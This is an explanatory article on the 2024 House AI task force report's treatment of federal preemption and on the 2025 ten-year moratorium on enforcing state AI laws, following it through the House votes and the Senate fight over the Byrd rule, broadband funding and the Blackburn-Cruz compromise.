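# The House AI Task Force Report and the 2025 Attempt to Suspend State AI Laws

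## What the task force report said about overriding state AI laws

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can make laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general AI law, but the states have moved faster. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in May 2024, and legislators in other states introduced hundreds of AI bills that year. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails, so Congress could override state AI laws. Lawyers call this preemption.

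A bipartisan House task force examined federal preemption of state AI laws in a December 2024 report. Five months later, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, has long argued that Congress should settle the main rules for AI before the states do, and his own 2026 bills reflect that view.

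### The task force

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, created the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2024. Each appointed twelve members. Obernolte, who has a degree in AI and built a video game business before entering politics, became chairman, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, became co-chairman.

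Much of the task force's work took place in private. In the podcast *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), Adam Thierer, who gave evidence to the task force, recalled members listening and debating for hours. Thierer is a fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes free markets and limited government, and he had come to argue for preemption.

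The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. The report had more than 250 pages, with 66 findings in fifteen chapters, and no legal force. In the official announcement, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from the office of Hakeem Jeffries, Obernolte described a roadmap for Congress and Lieu called the report "only the first step". The task force's work ended when it delivered the report, as Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) note in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, and any follow-up fell to the next Congress.

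The task force report favored small steps, sector by sector, starting from existing law. Thierer counted more than twenty uses of "flexible" or "flexibility" in it. Preemption fits awkwardly with this sector-by-sector approach, because a single decision about all state AI laws would affect medicine, banking, schools and policing at once.

### How federal law overrides state law

The preemption chapter takes up eight pages. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". It can be express, when Congress writes into a statute which state laws are displaced, or implied, when courts infer it from a federal law's structure or purpose. Courts may infer it, for instance, because nobody could obey both the federal and the state rule, or because Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. Since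 Congress has passed no general AI law, courts have little from which to infer preemption, and overriding state AI laws broadly would in practice require an express provision.

Those words can leave the states a good deal of power or almost none. The task force illustrated the range with laws already in force:

- A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed. The example is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Hospitals and insurers everywhere must meet its privacy rules, and a state may protect medical records more strictly.
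- A ceiling is a federal maximum that states may not exceed. Here the task force pointed to the E-SIGN Act of 2000, under which an electronic signature is as good as one in ink. States cannot pile on requirements of their own that would undo that.
- Congress can also write the rule and let the states help to enforce it. Under COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, state attorneys general can sue companies that break the federal rules on collecting data from children.

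Asking whether Congress should preempt state AI laws is too coarse, because two members could both answer yes and have opposite laws in mind. Suppose Congress required AI developers to publish the results of safety tests. California could also demand an outside audit if the requirement were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Even under a ceiling, its attorney general might still be able to sue a developer for failing to publish.

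### One rule or fifty

The task force's case for preemption is that a company selling the same software in every state would have only one set of rules to learn and would spend less on compliance. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, offers some support for this. State bills define terms such as "high-risk", "developer" and "deployer" differently, and many do not even agree on what AI is. A large company can pay lawyers to sort out the differences, but a start-up may not be able to. Even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, warned when he signed his state's AI law in 2024 that a patchwork of such laws would hold back innovation, and he asked Congress for a federal approach that would limit them.

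The size of the patchwork is harder to judge. Thierer reports that 743 AI bills were introduced in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. A company has to comply only with bills that pass, so these figures measure legislative interest better than they measure the burden on business.

The task force also listed the advantages of leaving regulation to the states, which were local tailoring, experimentation and flexibility. A state can fit a rule to its own conditions and amend it without waiting for Congress. Other states, and eventually Congress, can see how the rule works before they copy it. This argument has a long history in American law, where it is usually known by the phrase "laboratories of democracy".

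The case for preempting a state AI law depends largely on whether the law's effects stay inside the state. A rule on how local police use facial recognition mostly affects that state, but a rule on how a company trains a very large model affects other states too, because the company trains the model once and sells it everywhere. Thierer's main example is SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Thierer believes it would have regulated well beyond California's borders. The example supports preempting state rules on model development more than it supports preempting state rules on how schools, employers or the police use AI.

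### "Moratorium During a Learning Period"

The task force included a short passage on one form of preemption, titled "Moratorium During a Learning Period". A learning period is a limited time in which Congress bars new regulation while lawmakers gather information. The members listed it as an option but warned that some learning periods have continued indefinitely through repeated extensions. They added that Congress can bar state rules without setting its own.

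That remark describes what Congress has the power to do, without recommending that Congress do it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that reviewed the recent history of preemption, found that Congress "does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement". The major preemption laws have also tended to be bipartisan. They pass when supporters of regulation can strike a deal with an industry that would rather face one federal rule than many state rules.

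The Carnegie Endowment also sees a practical benefit in writing the federal rule first, since deciding on it helps show which state powers should be removed. If Congress sets a national standard for testing AI in medical devices, the state laws that conflict with it are fairly easy to identify. Without a standard, Congress would have to describe in the abstract every kind of state law it wants to stop, for a technology used in nearly every industry.

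### Five findings and one recommendation

The task force closed the subject with five findings:

- Preemption of state law on AI is complex.
- It has both benefits and drawbacks.
- Congress can leave room for state action, within floors or ceilings.
- Preemption can be multifaceted, so that one statute displaces state law on some points and spares it on others.
- The definitions in a preemptive law have to suit its purpose.

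Most of the report's findings on overriding state laws don't commit anyone to anything. The finding about definitions matters most in practice, because a statute that overrides state laws on "artificial intelligence" and defines the term loosely may also override state laws on ordinary software that has been in use for decades.

The chapter's only recommendation was that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws and regulations that already apply to AI in different sectors. It did not recommend preemption or a moratorium, though it listed a moratorium as one possibility among several.

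The report was even-handed enough that readers could find support for their own views in it. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses within days. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, wrote that the discussion of preemption showed the benefits of replacing the state patchwork with a national framework. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union drew the opposite conclusion from the same discussion, writing that federal law should be a floor that states can build on and that Congress should avoid cutting off their authority unnecessarily.

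### Where the learning-period idea came from

Thierer had proposed a learning period for AI more than six months before the report appeared. On 29 May 2024 the R Street Institute published his essay *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, and on 4 June Thierer (2024) presented the idea to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*, published by Tech Policy Press, credits him with suggesting it first.

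Thierer's proposal would have bound the federal government as well as the states. During the learning period, no government could create a general-purpose AI regulator, require licenses for AI systems or impose open-ended liability for algorithms, and confusing state and local rules would be overridden. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply to AI. Thierer accepted that education, insurance and law enforcement would need exceptions because states have traditionally overseen these areas. He did not say how many years the period should last. He wanted federal agencies to use the time to review which of their existing rules already covered AI. The task force later recommended a similar study but not the accompanying restrictions.

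Thierer offered two main precedents. One was the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), which barred states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access and multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. The ban was to last from October 1998 to October 2001. States that already taxed internet access could continue to do so. Congress also set up a commission that included state and local representatives and gave it eighteen months to study and report on the taxation of online commerce, as Buchalter recounts in *Congress Debates Moratorium on Internet Taxation*.

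The tax ban began as a true learning period, with an end date and people appointed to do the learning. But lawmakers extended it eight times and then made it permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service, which writes analyses for members of Congress. The permanent ban became law on 24 February 2016, more than seventeen years after the original act. Thierer counts this as a success because he thinks the ban protected a young industry, but it is also a clear example of what the task force warned about.

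The other precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, in which Congress limited federal regulation of the new business of carrying people into space. By Thierer's account, that limit expires in 2028. Because the act restrained federal regulators, it offers little guidance on relations between Washington and the states. The internet ban did restrain the states, but it limited only their power to tax. Neither is close to a general bar on state regulation of a technology that, as Thierer wrote, "touches almost every field".

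It is uncertain whether his essay influenced the task force. He testified to its members on preemption, which is an obvious way the idea could have reached the report. But Congress was familiar with learning periods well before he applied them to AI, and in the podcast he claimed no credit for the passage. He remembered "a very icy reception" to his request for a ceiling, with few supporters beyond Obernolte and, to a degree, Lieu. He could not recall any mention of preemption in the more than one hundred AI bills then before Congress.

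The finished report disappointed him. He liked its tone and incremental method, but wrote in the reaction that Iyer and Hendrix printed that it "completely punts" on the growing patchwork of state laws. Without action on preemption, he argued, the states would impose heavier rules that could make the good recommendations irrelevant. In the podcast, he described the proposed study as a way of "chickening out".

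This is probably a fair description of the politics. Lieu said that finding consensus across party lines was not easy, and a divided committee can usually agree on a study. But it is a weaker criticism of the recommendation, because a Congress that means to override state laws needs to know which ones exist and where federal law already covers the same ground.

Thierer tried again on 3 April 2025, in comments to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He still preferred that Congress preempt state barriers comprehensively, but he conceded that the proper scope of preemption was legally difficult and politically contentious, and that Congress might not be able to agree on a federal framework. He wrote that a learning period "offers a way out of this predicament". Congress could stop states from writing their own rules without first agreeing on national ones, which reverses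 the order that the Carnegie Endowment found in earlier preemption laws. In May the same committee released the moratorium text. Thierer praised it as "an ambitious approach" but said that he had written none of the language, according to a news report that the R Street Institute excerpted under the title *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

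## The ten-year moratorium in the House bill

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text of the moratorium on Sunday, 11 May 2025, two days before his committee met to vote on it. The moratorium was a small part of the large tax and spending package that House Republicans were moving through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority. Guthrie's committee had to find at least $880 billion in deficit reduction over ten years. The moratorium was one subsection of section 43201, the AI provision, which came in the committee's communications chapter, right after a plan to auction radio spectrum.

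### From the task force to the bill

The best evidence about who wrote the moratorium comes from Guthrie. On 14 May he told a reporter that the language came from Obernolte and members of the task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). A week later, Privacy Daily's *House Republican* article described Obernolte as instrumental in the drafting and cited Guthrie again, but it relied on the earlier report, so it is not independent evidence. When Obernolte answered critics that month, he said "we specifically carved out exemptions" for general consumer laws, which suggests that he helped write the text.

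Guthrie didn't name the other task force members. They were probably Republicans, since the committee's Democrats voted as a bloc against the moratorium.

None of this shows that the report shaped the provision. By Thierer's account, Obernolte was one of the few members who welcomed preemption when the task force discussed it, so he might well have pressed for a moratorium even if the report had never mentioned one. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo explaining section 43201 to members, *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025), does not mention the task force or its report. Obernolte did bring up the task force when the committee met. According to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), he urged Congress to follow the federal framework that the task force had crafted. But he was arguing for the federal law he wanted next,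 and the report had not recommended suspending state laws in the meantime.

Thierer's proposal is the other possible source. He sent the committee his comments on 3 April. At a hearing on 8 May, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked technology executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period" for state AI rules. Cruz also said Congress had enacted a ten-year ban on internet taxes in 1998, but that ban originally lasted three years. The next day, Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, published an article calling for a learning period if Congress could not agree on its own rules. Guthrie's text followed on 11 May.

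*Policy analysis*, which Zweifel-Keegan wrote for the privacy association IAPP, concluded from this sequence that lawmakers in the two chambers had been coordinating. That seems likely, since Cruz mentioned the ten-year length before the House text was public. How much the drafters took from Thierer is less clear. His comments presented the idea to the right committee at the right time, but section 43201 does not contain the phrase "learning period". Both men may have contributed, with Obernolte drafting a provision that Thierer had helped to popularize.

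Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who had served on the task force, saw the moratorium as a departure from its work. She told the committee that the members had produced thoughtful proposals and that Congress had enacted none of them, which she blamed on lobbying by technology companies. She said a ban on state rules would ensure more inaction. Lieu, the task force's co-chairman, voted against the full bill along with the other House Democrats, but the bill was mostly about taxes and spending, so his vote is poor evidence of how he saw the moratorium's link to the report.

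### The money and the ban

Subsection (a) of the House text, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces, gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to spend by 30 September 2034. Subsection (b) required the department to spend the money on its own computer systems, by replacing old business software with commercial AI, adopting AI models that made its work more efficient, and improving its cybersecurity.

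Subsection (c) was the moratorium. For ten years from enactment, no state, city or county could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

The bill included the spending partly for procedural reasons. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike provisions without a real budgetary effect from a reconciliation bill, and Obernolte told the committee that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of modernizing federal technology. As Zweifel-Keegan reconstructed the argument, conflicting state laws would slow the spread of the commercial AI that the department meant to buy. The connection is thin, because the money was for one department's internal systems while the ban covered AI used by landlords, hospitals, banks and everyone else.

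The ban applied only to enforcement. States could have kept existing AI laws and passed new ones, but officials could not have enforced them for ten years. DLA Piper pointed out that the text did not settle what would happen after that. States might or might not have been able to punish companies for what they did during the ban. It was also unclear whether private citizens could still sue under state AI laws, because the ban was addressed to states and localities. The drafters listed "civil liability" among the burdens they wanted to prevent, which suggests that they meant to stop such suits too.

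Some state legislators thought Congress had no power to impose the moratorium. A group led by Katie Fry Hester of Maryland and Michelle Lopes Maldonado of Virginia, both Democrats, cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

### Definitions

The bill used the definition of AI in a 2020 federal law, which describes it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that used AI even in part.

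The broadest term, "automated decision system", meant any computational process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition covers formulas that rank job applicants and statistical credit scores, which lenders were using long before chatbots became a concern. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) argued that the definitions could also cover the algorithms that choose what people see on social media.

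Nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, by Zweifel-Keegan's count, and most of those laws included rules specifically on automated decisions. The moratorium would have suspended those rules, but the rest of each law would have stayed in force if courts could separate the two.

### Exceptions

The House text allowed a state to keep enforcing a law that met these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning so that people could adopt AI more easily.
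- It imposed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, data handling, documentation or liability. A requirement was still acceptable if it came from federal law, or if a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on other systems with comparable functions.
- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a literal reading required a law to meet all of them to be exempt. An ordinary fraud statute would fail under that reading because its purpose is not to promote AI. But Frazier and Thierer's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) treated the conditions as separate exceptions, as did the law firm Covington's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), published in Inside Global Tech.

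Their reading fits the whole text better. A law written mainly to promote AI will rarely be a generally applicable law, so the literal reading would leave the words about general laws with almost no use. A court could also have decided that a general fraud statute does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exception. Frazier and Thierer noted that judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it clearly said so, though lawyers disagree about whether that presumption applies to express preemption. Obernolte's side was probably right, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by writing "or".

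### Changes before the floor vote

Republicans made two changes to the moratorium between the committee vote and the House vote. They limited it to AI "entered into interstate commerce", and they exempted any provision of state law to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material and preserve criminal penalties for abuses of AI.

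The commerce wording made little difference to companies or their critics, since most commercial AI is sold across state lines. It may have mattered more for a state's rules for its own agencies. Haykel thought a New Hampshire law stopping state agencies from using AI to manipulate or surveil the public would probably survive, because it did not regulate interstate commerce. He was less sure about a Maine law on facial surveillance, which also restricts agreements between public bodies and outside suppliers.

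### Four kinds of state law

Colorado's 2024 law is the clearest example of a law whose enforcement the moratorium would have blocked. It places duties on companies that develop and use "high-risk" AI systems, so it is neither a general law nor one designed to speed up AI adoption. Most of the law was due to take effect in February 2026, so the moratorium could have delayed the start of enforcement by a decade.

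Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general in Colorado, told IAPP that the state might get around the moratorium by bringing a case against the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice and leaving automated decisions out of the complaint. That could work against a company that lied about its hiring software, but it would be less useful against one that only failed to do the paperwork the AI law required.

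It is harder to say whether the moratorium would have blocked Tennessee's law protecting artists' voices and images from unauthorized AI imitation. Tennessee could have defended a rule against exploiting a singer's voice without permission as generally applicable, since such a rule can cover human impersonators and computers equally, but it could not have defended a rule aimed at voice-cloning software that way. The late exemption would have preserved any criminal penalties, but it did not cover civil liability, which a singer would have needed to win damages. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was worried enough about the law to say that Congress should not impose a moratorium before passing its own protections.

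States could most likely still have enforced general consumer-fraud statutes against chatbots. If a company falsely advertises its chatbot as a licensed therapist, a state can prosecute that lie as it would one about a telephone counseling service, without any special rule for AI. The risk lay in how the exceptions were drafted. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accepted in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* that one could reasonably read the text as preserving state privacy law, but she warned against counting on courts to agree.

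The moratorium's effect on criminal deepfake laws changed in the ten days before the House vote. Guthrie's first text might have prevented a state from prosecuting someone for publishing AI-generated sexual images of a real person, unless the state's law treated images faked by other means the same way. The House version clearly allowed the prosecution but left unclear whether the victim could sue under the same law, because the exemption covered a provision only "to the extent" that it carried a criminal penalty.

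That exemption would have let a state keep an AI rule in force by making violations a crime, which supporters of lighter regulation probably did not intend. Colorado, for example, might have made it a misdemeanor for developers to breach their duties under its AI law.

### Obernolte and the attorneys general

On 16 May a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject the moratorium, arguing that it would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. Four days later, Obernolte told Privacy Daily that their consumer protection argument was "spurious" because states could still enforce laws on deceptive business practices, as long as those laws did not specifically target AI.

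He was probably right about ordinary fraud laws, but states had also begun to write consumer protections specifically for AI. Utah required companies to disclose in some circumstances that a customer was dealing with generative AI. Illinois had passed a law that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it. Haykel judged that the moratorium would likely void both laws. The Markup reported that in California alone, the moratorium would have made more than 20 laws signed in the previous year unenforceable.

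Obernolte's distinction between general and AI-specific laws therefore describes the provision fairly well, but in drawing it he also conceded much of what worried the attorneys general. A state that found a gap in its general laws could have filled it only with a rule that treated comparable technologies alike. Frazier and Thierer thought this was manageable, suggesting that a state concerned about AI discrimination in lending could instead strengthen its anti-discrimination rules for all automated decision systems. But the moratorium covered those systems too, so that rule might have been blocked unless it also applied to lending decisions made in other ways.

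### Compared with the report and with Thierer's proposal

The table sets the House provision beside the task force report and the learning period that Thierer proposed in 2024.

| | Task force report | House provision | Thierer's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments restrained | No position | State and local | Federal, state and local |
| Length | No figure | Ten years | No figure |
| Federal standard | Floors and ceilings both possible | None | None required |
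| Review of existing law | Study of federal and state law | None | Review by federal agencies |
| Room left for states | Congress can preempt some matters and spare others | General laws, laws promoting AI, criminal penalties | General laws, with exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement |

The House bill departs most clearly from the report by omitting the study, which was the preemption chapter's only recommendation. The study would have cost very little compared with the $500 million software budget. It might not have survived the Byrd rule either, but Congress could have commissioned it separately and waited for the results.

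The task force had said that a law's definitions should suit its purpose. The moratorium's definitions did so if Republicans wanted to stop every state rule aimed at algorithms, but they covered far too much if the main worry was fifty sets of rules for the companies building advanced AI.

The provision had an end date, but a later Congress could have extended it, the danger the task force had pointed out. Ten years was already long compared with the two to four years that Governor Polis of Colorado supported. Obernolte himself told the committee that "no one wants this to go on for ten years", but the bill had no clause ending the moratorium early if Congress passed a national law.

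Thierer's plan was stricter than the House provision in one respect, because it would have restrained the federal government too. Frazier and Thierer confirmed that Congress and federal agencies could still issue new AI rules under the House text. But the House provision, Section 43201, was stricter on the states. It left out Thierer's exceptions for particular fields and applied to existing AI laws as well as new ones. Thierer had defended a moratorium on "NEW" state enactments in a post quoted in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025).

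### The House votes

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, which he called a giveaway to big technology companies. The amendment failed by 24 votes to 29. On 14 May the committee approved the communications chapter, including the moratorium, by 29 votes to 24. Some news reports, including The Markup's, gave the result as 30 to 24, but the committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) shows that this was the vote on the health chapter.

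The House Budget Committee voted down the wider bill on 16 May, but Republican leaders soon revived it. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, then tried and failed to strike the moratorium in the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. The House voted 217 to 212 for terms that treated the revised text as already agreed and barred members from offering amendments to it on the floor, as recorded in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 1* (2025).

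The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Because the full House never voted on the moratorium separately, the result shows only that the moratorium did not make Republicans abandon their main tax and spending bill. Guthrie later admitted, in a remark quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, that the moratorium's supporters had done too little to prepare their own side: "We didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've."

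## How the Senate removed the moratorium

The moratorium had little chance of passing the Senate as an ordinary bill. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats. Budget reconciliation required only a simple majority, but the moratorium had to satisfy the Byrd rule.

### The Byrd rule

Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to a provision that affects spending or revenue if that effect is "merely incidental" to the provision's policy aim. According to Inside Global Tech, if the presiding officer upholds the objection, the Senate needs 60 votes to overrule the decision. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on the chamber's rules and reviews the text before it reaches the floor.

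Obernolte prepared for this problem when the House committee met on 14 May. He argued that the bill needed the moratorium to "safeguard" the Commerce Department's $500 million, and his phrase "a necessary term and condition" closely followed the Byrd rule's language. The moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of a federal outlay, according to *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI.

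A federal grant can easily meet that test, because the government can set conditions for recipients. But the House text offered the states no money, so its ban was not a condition of funding. Inside Global Tech warned that the parliamentarian could find any budget effect merely incidental. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, thought a standalone ban was unlikely to survive.

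### Cruz's broadband condition

On 5 June, Ted Cruz released a different version that attached the moratorium to BEAD, the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress had created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. His text added $500 million for AI infrastructure, and states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

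Accounts of this first Senate text differ. Roll Call described the ban as a condition of funding, but Alvarez (2025) wrote in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a Center for American Progress report, that it would have bound every state, even those that did not accept the money. By her account, Cruz tied the ban more closely to the funding after the parliamentarian raised concerns. He also dropped the House's exemption for criminal penalties, which might have left states unable to prosecute some AI-related crimes.

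### Which money was at stake

Cruz said that only the new $500 million depended on the moratorium, while Democrats said that the whole $42.45 billion did. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, the new money came to less than $9 million each, and the original fund to about $760 million each. California might well have turned down the smaller sum to keep its AI laws, but few states could have afforded to lose the larger one.

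The dispute depended on the difference between obligating money and paying it out. The Commerce Department had already obligated the original $42.45 billion, or legally committed it to the states, but no state had received its full award. Cruz's text let the department "deobligate", or take back, a grant if a state broke the moratorium. *The AI Moratorium*, by the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025), argued that this power clearly covered the old grants as well as the new money. Even if a state refused the new money, the department could withdraw its original grant for poor performance, and the state would then have to accept the moratorium to get the money back.

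The parliamentarian's position changed as the text did:

- On 21 June Democrats and Republicans learned that she had cleared a revised version. It called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. Democratic staff told Axios (2025) that it passed because parts of the section now had a small budgetary effect.
- By 26 June she had reopened her review. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that the provision needed a rewrite. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed it, called the new review "unusual but wonderful" in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025).
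- On 27 June she allowed the provision as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Senate Democrats. Cruz announced that "the issue is settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a statement listing the provision's supporters.

The redrafting that followed brought the text much closer to Cruz's position. In an update to *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress accepted that the new text addressed nearly all of its concerns about the original fund. However, the final compromise, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), let the department take back "grant funds" from any state that accepted some of the new money and then broke the moratorium, and it did not limit that power to the new money. A state could protect its original grant by declining the new money, but one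 that accepted it might have put both at risk.

Cantwell argued that states would not have a free choice, because Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money. This was a prediction about how Lutnick would use his powers, but he had encouraged it by writing that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which an optional program worth a few million dollars per state could hardly do.

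Companies might also have been able to enforce the moratorium by suing states. Bullock and Arnold pointed out that the text barred participating states from enforcing AI laws without making the loss of federal money the only penalty. Courts had allowed airlines to sue over state rules that a similarly worded federal law displaced. The lawyers thought a right to sue created a second Byrd rule problem, because it is not a condition of a grant between Washington and a state. The parliamentarian did not appear to have ruled on this problem.

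### The Republican split

Lutnick and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks joined Cruz in supporting the measure, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that small firms could least afford to comply with many different state laws.

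Other Republicans objected for different reasons. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to preserve state laws, including Tennessee's, that protect children online and artists' voices and likenesses. Rand Paul of Kentucky thought the moratorium was federal overreach. Hawley told Axios that narrowing it might make it more acceptable, but asked, "why are we doing this at all? I want to regulate." Some Republicans also disliked that Cruz had put popular broadband grants at risk by moving the moratorium into BEAD.

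Seventeen Republican governors opposed the provision, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been White House press secretary in President Trump's first term. The House had passed its version of the bill by a single vote. Andrews's IAPP article, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, reported that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would not support the final bill if it contained the AI language.

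Exemptions might have satisfied Blackburn, but they could do little to satisfy people who thought Congress should not suspend state laws at all. If all the Democrats voted for removal, a majority would require only four Republicans.

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

In the week before the vote, Blackburn privately proposed a shorter moratorium with exemptions, according to Axios. On Sunday, 29 June, she announced a deal with Cruz that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed kinds of generally applicable law that states could still enforce, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

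In the new text, the Senate drafters also corrected the "and" joining the House version's main exceptions to "or", so a law no longer had to promote AI to count as a general law.

But they added a new test, which allowed a general law to address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that this phrase applied to every kind of law on the list. If so, Tennessee's voice law would probably fail, because a law aimed at AI imitations burdens AI companies almost exclusively.

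Supporters of the moratorium read the text differently. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reason for its article *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* that the longer exemption made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive. Naming those laws probably would have helped Tennessee in court. But the state would still have had to show that the burden was fair, and Blackburn had wanted the law to be safe without a lawsuit.

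Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post. She warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect ...* that social media companies would use the burden test against families and state attorneys general suing them over addictive algorithms. Her concern was serious because the amendment applied the test to common law, the judge-made rules behind many injury claims, and its definition of automated decision systems could cover algorithms that recommend videos.

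Her robocall example was weaker. She said the amendment would block state laws, some more than 40 years old, on automatic telephone dialers. The definition required a system to produce a score or recommendation that replaces a human decision, and a dialer that only works through a list of numbers doesn't obviously do that.

The compromise also failed to win over many of the people it was meant to reassure. On 30 June Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, quoted objections from Songwriters of North America and from Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attacked the deal from the right.

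Blackburn withdrew her support that night, little more than a day after announcing the agreement. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, quoted in *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the section. Its co-sponsors were Markey, Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, and two more Democrats.

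### The vote

The Senate reached the amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during an all-night session of votes on the budget bill. Cruz spoke first, saying that the compromise "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, but that "outside interests" had opposed it. He named China, Governor Newsom of California and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, among others. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* pointed out that he left out the Republican governors.

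Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. He said he recognized that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

Blackburn thanked him for his work but said there were "problems with the language." She also argued that Congress had failed to pass an online privacy law or the NO FAKES Act, a bill to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies, while the states had acted. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate. She asked for a recorded vote.

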